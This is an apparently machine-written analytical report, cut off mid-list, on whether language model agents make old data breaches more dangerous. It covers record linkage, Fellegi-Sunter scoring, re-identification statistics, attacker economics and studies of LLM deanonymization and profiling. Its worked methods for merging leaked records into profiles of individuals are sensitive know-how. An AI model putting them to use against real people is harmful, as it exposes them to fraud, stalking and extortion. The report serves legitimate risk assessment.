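# Language model agents and old data breaches: aggregation into profiles of individuals, how to evaluate it and how to limit it

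## Old leaks and how records about one person are matched

Breach data consists of records that someone took from an organisation or device without permission and that others have since passed on, sold or published. Billions of these records are in circulation. Most hold only a few facts about a person, and many are stale, meaning at least one fact in them, such as an address, password or employer, may no longer be true.

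A single outdated record is of limited use to a criminal, but several records about the same person are more useful because one may hold the name, another the phone number and another the home address. Aggregation means linking records from several sources and merging them into one description of a person. A targeting profile is a description detailed enough to help someone choose that person as a target, or deceive, extort or find them.

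Statisticians have worked on matching records about the same person since the 1940s, and ordinary software does it easily when the data is tidy. Leaked data rarely is, which is why there is interest in using language model agents. These are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as search or code, and they can read material that matching software cannot.

### What the leaks contain

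The most familiar kind of breach data is the account table, a list of customers or users copied from an organisation's database. Its fields depend on what data the organisation needed. In January 2026 researchers found an unprotected server with 8.7 billion records on people in China, and the security company SpyCloud extracted 6.38 billion unique records from a copy. These were in 39 tables with different fields. About 70% of the records had a phone number and 57% a full name, but only 12% had a physical address, 8% an email address and 7% a password. One table of 866 million rows paired phone numbers with device identifiers and had no names. Another, of 254 million rows, had only email addresses, usernames and passwords. Some columns added no information, because whoever built the collection had filled them by decoding Chinese national ID numbers, which encode the holder's birth date, sex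 and place of registration.

Each line of a credential list holds only a username or email address, a password and sometimes the site they were used on. Compilers make these lists by combining data from many breaches. Buyers then use automated tools to try each login on other sites, hoping the owner reused the password.

Logs from password-stealing malware (infostealers) differ from both because everything in one log comes from one infected device, so its records don't need to be matched to each other. According to Malwarebytes' *24 billion stolen records exposed online. Here’s what to do* (2026), a single log can include the passwords stored in every browser, the session cookies that keep a user signed in, the text the browser fills into forms, and details of the device.

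Breaches also expose unstructured files such as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and scans. Counts of leaked records tend to omit these files because they are not divided into uniform records. Lab 1, a company that analyses breached data, examined 141 million files from 1,297 incidents and found human resources data in 82% of the incidents and US Social Security numbers in half, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO. One such file is enough for an incident to be counted, so these percentages do not show how many people the files describe. They do suggest that the fullest accounts of individuals, such as a CV, a sick note or a contract with a home address, are likely to be in the part of breach data that is hardest to search.

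### Why old leaks keep circulating

On 12 June 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a publicly accessible database of 24 billion records, totalling more than 8.3 terabytes. According to *24 Billion Stolen Credentials Exposed in Massive Data Leak* (Paganini, 2026), the records came from 36 sources. More than 30 of these were channels on the messaging app Telegram, but they supplied only about 1.7 billion records. The owner had labelled 22.6 billion records "collections". The researchers never established what the label covered because the database went offline soon after they found it. A repackaged compilation of old breaches made up 146 million of the records.

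The figure of 24 billion counts rows rather than people. The researchers could not tell how many rows were duplicates, how old most of them were or how many people they concerned. The 8.3 terabytes average roughly 350 bytes a record, enough for a web address, a username and a password, but not much more. Published accounts differ in how they describe the data's age. Malwarebytes thought the collection was more heavily weighted towards fresh infostealer logs than earlier compilations had been, while *Billions of stolen passwords found online* (2026), from the New Zealand government's advice site Own Your Online, described a mix of older breaches and newer malware data. Both descriptions are only informed impressions, because nobody could date most of the records.

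Tom's Guide's *26 billion records exposed online in biggest data leak ever* described an earlier compilation and mentioned one of 3.2 billion records from 2021. The 26 billion records came in 3,800 folders, each for a separate leak, according to be.brussels' *How to check if you're affected by this massive data leak*. Much of the same material probably appears in successive compilations, because data is easy to copy and closing one server does not delete the copies. Old data also keeps some of its value because people reuse passwords and rarely change them, and birth dates never change. How fast the other facts in a leak go out of date would need to be measured.

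The contents of a leak sometimes show roughly when the data was stolen. One table on the Chinese server, apparently from a ride-hailing app, included nobody born after 2006. The app's minimum age for riders is 16, so SpyCloud put the theft at around 2022. Whoever compiled the data on the server still included the table about four years later.

Some compilers of leaked data already combine it as a business. *Two exposed databases held over 3.5 billion records* (Arntz, 2026) describes two finds made public in November. One was a collection of about 2 billion stolen logins in 8,471 folders, and the other was a server with almost 1.64 billion records on people in mainland China, drawn from identity registration, schools, telecoms, payment and business systems. Some of the server's rows linked a child's name to a school, a class and a parent's contact details. The security firm UpGuard concluded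 from the way the records were organised that someone had combined them to run an illicit lookup service.

### Identifiers, and two kinds of error

Matching records about one person depends on fields that two sources have in common. A direct identifier is a field that nearly always points to one person, such as an email address or a national identity number. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date or a postcode, does not identify a person by itself but may do so in combination with others. Re-identification means attaching a real identity to a record that lacks a name and other direct identifiers, usually by using quasi-identifiers.

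If two records share a direct identifier, a plain database query can join them. For example, SpyCloud started with 133 email addresses at one Chinese ministry, which appeared in 207 records. Searching the rest of the collection for the ID and phone numbers in those records brought the total to 563 records, or about four per address. This kind of lookup requires no inference, and it accounts for much of what an aggregator can get.

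People keep several email addresses and change phones, and clerks mistype, so fixed rules that require exact agreement tend to miss true matches, though they make few false ones. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* describes this pattern in official data. Finding the missed matches requires accepting imperfect agreement between quasi-identifiers, which will sometimes link records about different people.

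Recall and precision measure how well a matcher performs. Recall is the share of true matches it finds, and precision is the share of the matches it returns that are correct. False matches, which attribute a record to the wrong person, lower precision.

Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe an early example with high recall and precision. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, without a shared identification number. The program found about 98.3% of the true matches (recall), and about 99.3% of its links were correct (precision). Matching records across leaks is unlikely to be as accurate, because Newcombe's records came from official registers in a single province and had the same few fields on every form.

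### Linking records step by step

Newcombe's problem is now called record linkage, or entity resolution. It involves deciding which records in one or more datasets refer to the same person or organisation, and the general procedure has changed little since Newcombe's work.

Matching begins with cleaning the files. This means aligning their columns, so that "surname" in one corresponds to "last_name" in another, and splitting any field that holds a whole address. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) lists a dozen smaller repairs, including removing punctuation and titles, recognising nicknames, putting dates into one format and catching the dummy dates, such as 1 January 1900, that forms fill in by default. In the paper's toy example, two uncleaned files describe the same four people, but an exact join on first and last name finds only one of them. Cleaning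 does not catch every misspelling, so many matchers also measure how similar two strings are. "Marrow" and "Marow" differ by one edit in six letters, which gives a score of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, whereas an exact comparison would give 0.

Next the matcher limits the pairs it will compare. Newcombe's two files yield 3.9 billion possible pairs, and the 24 billion records in the June database yield close to 300 billion billion. Blocking reduces the number by sorting records into groups, or blocks, that agree on something easy to check, and comparing only within each group. Newcombe grouped families whose surnames had the same phonetic code. Blocking saves time but can miss matches, because a record in the wrong block is never compared with the one it matches, and no later step can recover the missed match.

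Within each block, the matcher scores every pair of records, adding points for fields that agree and subtracting points for fields that disagree. The classic scheme uses two thresholds to decide which pairs to link. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk for review.

Loosening the threshold for a match reduces the number of true matches missed but increases the number of false ones. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) found this trade-off in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, when they added a scoring step to the fixed rules that link English hospital admissions. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters to the person linking the records. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages will not weigh a false match as a hospital does.

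Last, the matcher groups the matched pairs by person and merges each group into one record. The simplest method puts records A, B and C in the same group if A matches B and B matches C. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one false link can then combine the records of two strangers. A more cautious method compares each new record with only one representative of the group, but it tends to leave out records that belong there. If a group contains two home addresses, merging also requires deciding which one is current.

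### The Fellegi-Sunter score

The most widely used way of scoring a pair comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. It needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to two different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software, treats m as a measure of data quality, which typing errors and house moves lower, and u as a measure of coincidence. Then:

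- agreement on a field adds log2(m/u) to the score;
- disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

This is everyday arithmetic for public agencies. Both formulas appear, for instance, in Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*.

Each point on the scale doubles the odds that two records belong to the same person. The scale must start from the odds before any fields are compared, which are very low in a large population. A total of W corresponds to a probability of 2^W / (1 + 2^W).

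Dana Marrow is an invented woman in an invented country of 10 million people. One leaked record comes from a shop and another from a clinic, and each describes some resident. Before any comparison, the chance that they describe the same resident is one in 10 million, or −23.25 points on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Suppose the two records have the same birth date, surname and town. Birth dates spread evenly over 70 years give 25,550 possibilities, one resident in a thousand is called Marrow, and one in two thousand lives in Dana's town.

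| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,550 | +14.57 | −4.32 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Town | 0.7 | 0.0005 | +10.45 | −1.74 |

Agreement on birth date and surname brings the total to 1.21, a probability of about 0.70. The probability is not higher because someone else could match on both fields. About 391 residents share Dana's birth date by chance, and one in a thousand of them has the surname Marrow, so on average there are 0.39 other people in the country who fit.

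If the towns in the two records match, the total rises to 11.66 and the probability passes 0.999. If they differ because Dana moved house between the two leaks, the total drops to −0.53 and the probability to about 0.41, even though both records are hers and one is just out of date.

The penalty for disagreement is small in real data as well as in the invented figures. For the English hospital records, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues put m at 0.95 for the day of birth but only 0.68 for the postcode. They put u for the postcode at 0.00001, so an agreeing postcode adds 16 points and a disagreeing one takes away 1.6. A field that often goes out of date therefore does little to rule a person out when it fails to match. Staleness mainly deprives the matcher of the evidence that agreement would have supplied, which it then has to find elsewhere.

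Context can make up for a missing field such as the town. If both records come from leaks about one employer with 5,000 staff, the starting odds that they describe the same person are one in 5,000, and a match on surname and birth date alone raises the probability above 0.999. The same match would leave real doubt in a national dataset. This matters for unstructured files, which often come from a single workplace.

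All of these calculations assume that the fields are independent, which they are not. If Dana had a twin sister living nearby, the sisters would share a surname, a birth date and a town, and the formula would rate their records as a match with a probability above 0.999. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that twins and other multiple births were a main source of false matches in their reference data, and that only the patient numbers could tell such children apart. Relatives at one address cause a milder form of this problem, as do overlapping fields such as a postcode and a street. Binette and Steorts cite work in which the independence assumption did little harm where the fields discriminated well between people, but reduced accuracy where they did not. Leaks with two or three weak fields belong in the second group.

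### What an agent adds in principle

The methods described so far work on columns. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* calls for several columns that do not closely predict one another, and warns that the program is not meant for a single column of unstructured text. Much breach data is unstructured text or tables whose layout varies by source. Until recently, an aggregator who wanted to use this data had to write a converter for each source or read it themselves.

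A language model can extract the same fields from a scanned letter, a chat export and a badly labelled spreadsheet, so that the scoring formula can use material it otherwise could not. Defenders already use models this way. Lab 1 used AI agents to go through its 141 million files, although BenefitsPRO's report gives no error rate for the agents. Han and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that large language models now match records well without training for the task.

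An agent can also decide what to look for next, whereas a conventional pipeline only compares the records it receives. With Dana's pair at 0.41, an agent could search for an explanation of the two towns and might find an old email in which a Dana Marrow tells a colleague that she is moving from one to the other. That would resolve the conflict and move the pair's score back towards what it would have been if the towns agreed. A fixed penalty for disagreement can't account for this, because the evidence is in a sentence of an email rather than in a record's fields.

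The email in that example helps only if it refers to the right Dana Marrow, which is itself a matching decision. A system trying to reconcile two records may well find an apparent explanation in someone else's correspondence. Reading more text gives an agent more chances to make both correct and incorrect matches, and only tests comparing agents with matching software can show which effect is larger.

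If two leaks share only a surname and birth date, and no other source mentions the person, the evidence supports a match probability of 0.70, and even a very capable agent cannot improve on that. An agent helps when there is further evidence in a form that older tools could not use. It adds almost nothing when a shared email address already links the records, because a query can join them in a fraction of a second.

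Language model agents can match records about one person across many sources. Whether this makes old leaks more dangerous depends on three unknowns: how much of the world's breach data falls between those two cases, how much of it is still true, and whether a criminal with a fuller profile does more damage than one with a long list of passwords.

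## Three views of what agents change

A criminal deciding whether to build a profile of someone weighs its cost against a better chance of success. Let p0 be the chance that an attempt on that person succeeds without the profile, p1 the chance with it, V the gain from a success and c the cost of the profile. Building it pays when

(p1 − p0) × V > c.

As an invented example, suppose a fraudulent message works on 0.2% of recipients, and on 0.7% when the sender uses a profile of the recipient to write it. If each success brings in $400, the profile is worth 0.5% of $400, or $2. Building it is then profitable if it costs $1 in computing, but not if it costs $5 in labour.

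The inequality closely resembles one in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016). Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argues that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain per attempt to exceed the average cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. In the example, the criminal pays to profile all thousand people to deceive seven of them, whereas an ordinary message would have deceived two.

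Disagreements about agents and old leaks are mostly about a single term of this inequality, and each view focuses on a different one. On the cost view, a high c used to protect people, and agents have lowered it. On the little-change view, p0 was already higher than it looks, because attackers could look people up long before agents existed, and most attackers did well enough from mass attacks that need no profile. On the data view, p1 is lower than it looks, because old records are often wrong, ambiguous or mislabelled.

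### The cost view

Facts about a person that are scattered across many places are hard to gather, even when each one is public. Lawyers and privacy researchers call the resulting protection practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record even though many of the entries were public in courthouses around the country.

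Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models have ended practical obscurity for people who post under pseudonyms. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single someone out, but hardly anyone unmasked ordinary pseudonymous accounts because doing so took either structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, which investigators kept for valuable targets. A model can read ordinary posts, pick out the identifying details and check candidates against them. It relies on clues that a good investigator would also notice, so the main change is the lower price. The team's agent identified about two-thirds of the people in one test and cost between $1 and $4 a person.

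This argument applies less directly to leaks, because the people in those tests had left long histories of comments or described their work in interviews, and a credential list contains no such text. It applies best to the emails, CVs and scanned letters in breach data, and least well to the tables that make up most of the headline counts.

Two other studies report the cost of building profiles, again from public material. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and reports profiles that were over 90% accurate, for less than $3 and in under ten minutes. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) profiled volunteers from their social media accounts for about 16 cents each. If a profile is worth $2, as in the example, building it is profitable at 16 cents but not at $4.

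The saving over human labour is smaller than these prices suggest. Chen and colleagues also timed human experts, who needed about 18 minutes per person. That labour costs $6 at $20 an hour but only 90 cents at $3 an hour, which may be less than the agent costs. The agent's main advantage was detail. With one model it found about 70 facts per person, 92% of them correct, while the experts found about 15, all correct. A fraudster who needs only an employer and a phone number has little use for the extra facts. The model also refused 30% of the requests. The researchers had chosen academics as subjects because their public records are unusually full.

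The inequality also leaves out people who do not want money. A stalker has one target and would have spent the $5, or a weekend, anyway. A lack of skill was more likely to hold such a person back. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, argues from largely anecdotal evidence that search agents also remove this barrier, by letting people without technical knowledge find details they can use for stalking or impersonation.

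### Tailoring an attack to each victim

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues extend the cost view to how criminals make money. They distinguish depth, where an attacker spends heavily on one valuable victim such as a bank, from breadth, where an attacker targets millions of people with one method that works on nearly all of them. Ransomware is an example of breadth. It locks every file on a machine because almost everyone wants their files back, even though a particular victim might pay far more to keep one photograph private. Finding such photographs on a million machines would cost more in labour than it earned. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model could read the files cheaply enough to combine depth with breadth, and ordinary people would then face the kind of attack that only valuable targets face now.

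They tested the reading part on the Enron emails, about half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the failed energy company. One test compared language models with software that companies use to detect sensitive data. The software found slightly more than 300 passwords with precision just below 70%, while a model found over 600 with precision above 95%. Running the software on the whole collection cost $1.50, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. They estimated that the extra spending made sense if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

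In a harder test, the researchers gave a model all of each employee's mail at once to see whether it could find blackmail material. It correctly worked out from hints spread over many messages that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Only one of the models they tried could do this reliably. Running it on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, compared with $2 in the example.

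A profile may be worth more for blackmail, though, because it can raise the gain as well as the chance of success. If the profile in the example also raised the average gain from $400 to $600, it would be worth 0.7% of $600 minus 0.2% of $400, or $3.40.

Models had their largest advantage on material that is hard to process, such as non-English text and scanned documents, which is common in breach data. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional software found only 21 passwords in each language, less than a tenth of its English total. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. In scanned US government files, a model found 708 genuine Social Security numbers, while conventional tools found 142.

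One of their experiments also shows that a search with a low cost per item can still be expensive when almost none of the items are useful. They ran a model over a million random images from the web to look for private financial information. It flagged 210 images, 12 of which contained such information. At about one cent an image, the search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each of the 12.

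None of these experiments linked records from different sources. The researchers already knew whose mail they were giving the model, whereas someone working with leaks has to work out which records belong to the same person. The Enron result is good evidence that a model can exploit a full file on a person, but little evidence of whether it could assemble one. The authors expected falling costs to make the more expensive attacks profitable, and that part of their argument gets stronger with time.

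### The little-change view

People were looking each other up in leaked data well before agents existed. In January 2020 US authorities seized the domain of WeLeakInfo.com, which claimed to hold over 12 billion records from more than 10,000 breaches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WeLeakInfo.com Domain Name Seized* (2020). Subscriptions lasted from one day to three months and allowed unlimited searches. Verdict reported that prices started at $2 a day and that customers could search by name, email address or username. A similar service, WeLeakInfo.to, later claimed to hold seven billion records and offered lifetime subscriptions. The authorities seized its domain in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WeLeakInfo.to and Related Domain Names Seized*.

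A customer who ran 200 searches in a day paid a cent for each. p0 should therefore be the chance of success with the best tool already on sale, and the benefit of an agent is its uplift, meaning how much it improves an actor's results beyond the best tools available without it. If a cheap lookup had already raised the success rate in the example from 0.2% to 0.5%, the agent's profile would add only 0.2 percentage points. That gain is worth 80 cents, so spending a dollar on computing would no longer be profitable.

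Officials described these services as search engines, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that the services could connect two records with no identifier in common. The operators of the illicit lookup service that UpGuard inferred from the Chinese server had combined several kinds of source, though. So the view that agents change little is strongest for people whose records share an email address or an ID number.

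Data brokers collect information about people from many places and sell something closer to a finished profile, and many do so legally. Casoria and Romano describe commercial platforms that merge people-search databases, public records and social media data into comprehensive identity profiles. Brokers can suffer breaches too. In *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach*, Troy Hunt, who runs a free service that tells people when their email address turns up in a breach, describes several partial data sets that criminals published and linked to National Public Data, a little-known aggregator. Hunt saw no clear way to trace the data back to the company. If the data did come from there, a legitimate business had aggregated it before the theft.

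Governments have had the means to join leaks for years. In February 2020 William Barr, then US attorney general, blamed China for the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management and for the intrusions at the health insurer Anthem and the hotel company Marriott. Barr said that such data could help China select intelligence targets, and press reports have described Chinese agencies using stolen data to identify American intelligence officers abroad. The public evidence is mostly statements by American officials, some unnamed, and China has denied responsibility. If the reports are right, c was never much of an obstacle for a state. Carlini and colleagues similarly expected the models of 2025 to add little for states, which already have the resources they need.

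### Why most people escape individual attention

The economic argument for the little-change view comes from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), in which Florêncio and Herley ask why so few people are harmed when so many have poor security. They answer that someone who attacks the whole internet pays for every attempt and cannot tell beforehand which ones will succeed, so an attack that would certainly work on one person can still lose money overall.

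Their main example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Together, these rates give one opened account for every million people tried. If 100 criminals run the same scheme, they all open the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of the money. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes more generally that attacks requiring effort for each victim will reach only a tiny fraction of people, because they are profitable only when the victim is worth much more than average.

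Two of those three percentages depend on how well a program can find information. *Position* reports that agents have found details such as pets' names. Suppose an agent could find the dog's name and the username for half of all people. The scheme would then open 2,500 accounts per million people. At $1 a person, the search would cost $1 million, so the criminal would need $400 from each account to break even. In 2011, the same scheme at the same price would have opened only one account, and the criminal would have needed $1 million from it.

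Competition would reduce this gain. If 100 criminals opened the same accounts, each account would have to yield $40,000 before any of them broke even. Criminals using similar agents on the same leaks would tend to produce similar profiles of the same people, so if c fell for everyone, V could fall too. The cost view usually leaves this out, and nobody yet knows how large the effect would be.

A study of cybercriminals' forum posts and chat messages offers some support for the little-change view. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages to study how members of the cybercrime underground use generative AI. They found little disruption. Beginners got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, and uptake was clearest in schemes that already ran in bulk, such as bot farming, social media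 fraud and writing approach emails. The study was not about aggregation, and it focused on the underground rather than on states or serious organised crime. Its finding on approach emails is also compatible with the cost view, since a sender would use a profile to write them.

Another sceptical argument that often comes up in this debate concerns how data gets stolen, rather than what anyone can do with it afterwards. In *Weekly Update 525*, Hunt (2026) complains about hype over AI as a cause of data breaches, and reports not having seen a single recent breach that AI orchestrated. In Hunt's examples, the culprits were young people who talked their way in over the phone.

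### The data view

Nobody seems to have published the data view as a complete argument, so this is a reconstruction, mainly from Hunt's accounts of checking breaches. On this view, no matcher can get more out of records than they contain. Some old records are out of date, some fit several people equally well, some describe nobody, and some come from a different organisation than the one named on their label. An agent using these records will often produce a wrong profile, so p1 stays close to p0 however easy profiles become to produce.

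A breach at the clothing company Carhartt shows how unreliable breached data can be. In August 2026 an extortion group released what it presented as the company's customer and employee data. Hunt (2026), in *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, first counted 24.9 million email addresses, close to the number that others were already reporting, but only 12.9 million remained after Hunt removed the test files, duplicates and dummy accounts. Most of the discarded addresses came from a standard set of made-up retail records for testing databases, which the company had apparently kept alongside its real ones. In the sample that Hunt examined, birth years ran evenly from 1924 to 1992, and about as many supposed customers were born in Lesotho as in the United States.

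Hunt considers the breach almost certainly genuine, so the mistake was to treat everything in it as customer data. For aggregation, mistaking a made-up record for a real one is worse than having an empty field. The made-up records had names, full birth dates and countries of birth, which are the fields used to match records. If a made-up record happens to match a real person's, an invented fact enters that person's profile.

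An AI agent did much of the investigation, which makes the case awkward for the data view. The agent recognised the test format within minutes, but at first it took the format as evidence that the files came from the company's analytics system. It attributed the size of the breach to the brand's popularity in streetwear, and it cited one odd email domain as proof of real customer data until Hunt noticed that those addresses also belonged to test accounts. It listed the signs of fabrication once Hunt asked about birth countries and birth years. An experienced analyst with an agent cleaned the data in about a day, but a criminal who accepted the agent's first explanation would have kept nearly 12 million worthless addresses.

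Other leaks have more ordinary faults, such as recycled data or an unknown source. A collection reported to contain 16 billion passwords held far fewer unique values, and Hunt traced most of it to infostealer logs that had been circulating for some time. Hunt has also found that people who offer stolen data often present an old breach as a new one, sometimes because someone else lied to them. In 2021 a seller advertised 70 million records as AT&T's. When the data resurfaced two and a half years later, Hunt could show that it was real but not where it came from, and AT&T denied being the source. Scientific American later described an AT&T breach affecting 73 million current and former customers. Hunt never established the source of another collection, which was 437 gigabytes.

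A record's source matters because it limits whom the record could describe. In the Dana Marrow example, knowing that both records came from one employer turned a probable match into a near-certain one. If somebody wrongly labels two files as that employer's, the matcher starts about 11 points too high and reports near certainty when the correct probability is 0.70.

### What errors cost an attacker

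Carlini and colleagues think that criminals can tolerate mistakes. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, they argue, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. Herley argues that attacking the wrong people can wipe out the entire profit. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the feature used to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. Few features are that informative, and even medical tests with decades of research behind them fall far short.

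Both can be right because they concern different attacks. An attacker who guesses wrong may waste only one automated email, or as much as an hour on the phone. Errors also do more damage when good targets are rare, as the million web images showed.

False matches reduce the value of profiles in the example. Suppose that a message built on the wrong person's details succeeds only 0.1% of the time, because the mistakes put the recipient on guard. If half of the profiles are wrong, the average success rate is 0.4%, and a profile is worth 80 cents instead of $2. If each profile costs $1, profiles are profitable only if more than about 58% of them describe the right person. A hospital or a census office would demand much higher accuracy. This suggests that the data view is enough by itself to refute the cost view only if the data are very bad or attempts are expensive.

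Searches that find nothing still cost money. The matchable share is the fraction of the people searched for who have any record in the data. If it is 30%, and the agent spends $1 on everyone, the average return per person is 30% of $2, or 60 cents. An attacker could avoid much of that waste by running a cheap lookup first and using the agent only on people who appear in the data. In that case the existing tools would make agents more profitable, a possibility that the cost view and the little-change view both leave out.

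### Four questions that divide the views

The three views can each be right about different people. How many people each view fits, and how much the difference matters, depend on four questions:

- Can agents link fragments that lookup services and matching software leave apart? If they cannot, a profile from an agent is no better than what attackers already have, and the little-change view holds even if computing is free.
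- How often do agents attach a record to the wrong person? The cost view can tolerate a fair number of false matches when attempts are cheap, but not when each attempt takes labour.
- How much of an old leak is still true? Stale records lower p1 even when every match is correct, because a profile with last decade's address and employer may persuade nobody.
- Does a fuller profile lead to more harm? The cost view needs p1 or V to rise noticeably with detail, and measurements of how cheaply and accurately an agent can build a profile do not show whether they do.

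## Whether agents link fragments better than matching software

Researchers attached names to anonymous records long before language models existed. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without names, using only his postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney later calculated that the same three facts single out 87% of the US population.

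Simple arithmetic makes the figure less surprising. Two sexes and birth dates spread over 70 years give 51,100 possible combinations. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, about 82% would have a combination that no other resident has.

Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in 2008 that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had published customers' film ratings without names for a competition, and they linked some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method allows for small differences in ratings and dates, and it gives more weight to agreement on films that few people have rated, much as the Fellegi-Sunter score gives more points for a rare surname. Researchers who compare language models with older software have tended to use a version of this method.

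### Being unique and being found

A person is unique in a population if nobody else shares the facts in their record. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. One dataset they used to check their method was a leaked Turkish civil registry of about 48 million people, which appeared online in 2016. They replaced every value with an arbitrary number before analysing it. Depending on which fields they kept, between 9% and 84% of the people in their extract were unique.

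Companies that release data without names sometimes argue that a match proves little, because someone outside the dataset may fit the same description. Rocher and colleagues answered by calculating how likely a match is to be right. Suppose each other person in a population of n has probability p of sharing someone's details. The chance that the person is unique is

(1 − p)^(n − 1).

If k other people share the details, a searcher who picks one of the matching people at random is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over the possible values of k gives the chance that the match is correct:

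(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

For Weld, np was about 0.54, so on average 0.54 other people would fit the description. There was therefore a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right person. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of having the right person would have been 99.8%.

These formulas assume that the searcher already has the same facts about a named person, and that the facts are correct. Often neither is true. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four known locations would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. But in 2007, when Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of location data by looking up their likely home addresses in a free directory, he succeeded for about 5%. *Agentic AI-Powered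 Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), which recounts the attempt, notes that the directory had no listing for 43% of the addresses the drivers had given.

*Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports that the best match between a photograph and a genome was seldom the right one, even when the researchers used people's actual physical traits instead of traits predicted from the photograph.

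An agent may be able to find the named facts that Krumm's single directory often lacked. It cannot make anyone more unique, so the room for improvement is the gap between 5% and 93%.

### How identification weakens in a larger population

A match that is convincing in a small group may be worthless in a whole country. Suppose a searcher matches on birth date alone, with the same 25,550 possible dates, and picks at random among the people who share a date. The expected share of correct identifications is the number of different birth dates in the group divided by the number of people. That share is about 98% in a group of 1,000, 83% in a group of 10,000, 25% in a group of 100,000 and a quarter of 1% in a country of 10 million.

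Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, found that two numbers describe the shape of such curves well. Entropy measures how much information the clues carry on average, and what they call tail complexity measures how far the population includes people with rare combinations of clues. They forecast that a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

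Tests of the law used 476 curves, from census fields to facial recognition. Its forecasts of performance in a population ten times larger than the one measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 points for methods that use machine learning.

The methods differed greatly in how well they scaled. One that recognised authors by their writing style did well in small groups, but its performance dropped quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. A facial recognition system that did about as well among 100 people was forecast to identify 62% of the world's population from a single photograph. A test on a few hundred people is therefore a poor guide to how well a method would work on a leak with millions, unless the researchers also measured how performance changed with group size.

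### Linking people by what they write

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Lermen and colleagues, who in one test asked an agent with web search to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who the users were because each had linked to their own LinkedIn profile. They gave the agent a summary of each user's posts, with names, web addresses and usernames removed, and it identified about two-thirds of the users.

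The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all of the others, which gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Searching for each person cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. Most of that range is above the $2 that a profile was worth to the hypothetical fraudster.

These people were easy to identify because the summaries still included their employers, universities and colleagues' names, and they had never tried to hide. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 users of academic forums, but only 9 of 36 people who had discussed careers in software. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many in the software group wrote about their field in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

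This first experiment did not compare the agent with ordinary software, and a search engine did an unknown part of the work. A second experiment removed the web. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, using three methods:

- The classical method was an adaptation of the Netflix attack. It compared people on a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones.
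- Embedding search turned a summary of each person into a list of numbers, so that people with similar descriptions had similar numbers, and returned the closest account.
- The reasoning method started from the closest accounts and had language models choose between them or reject them all.

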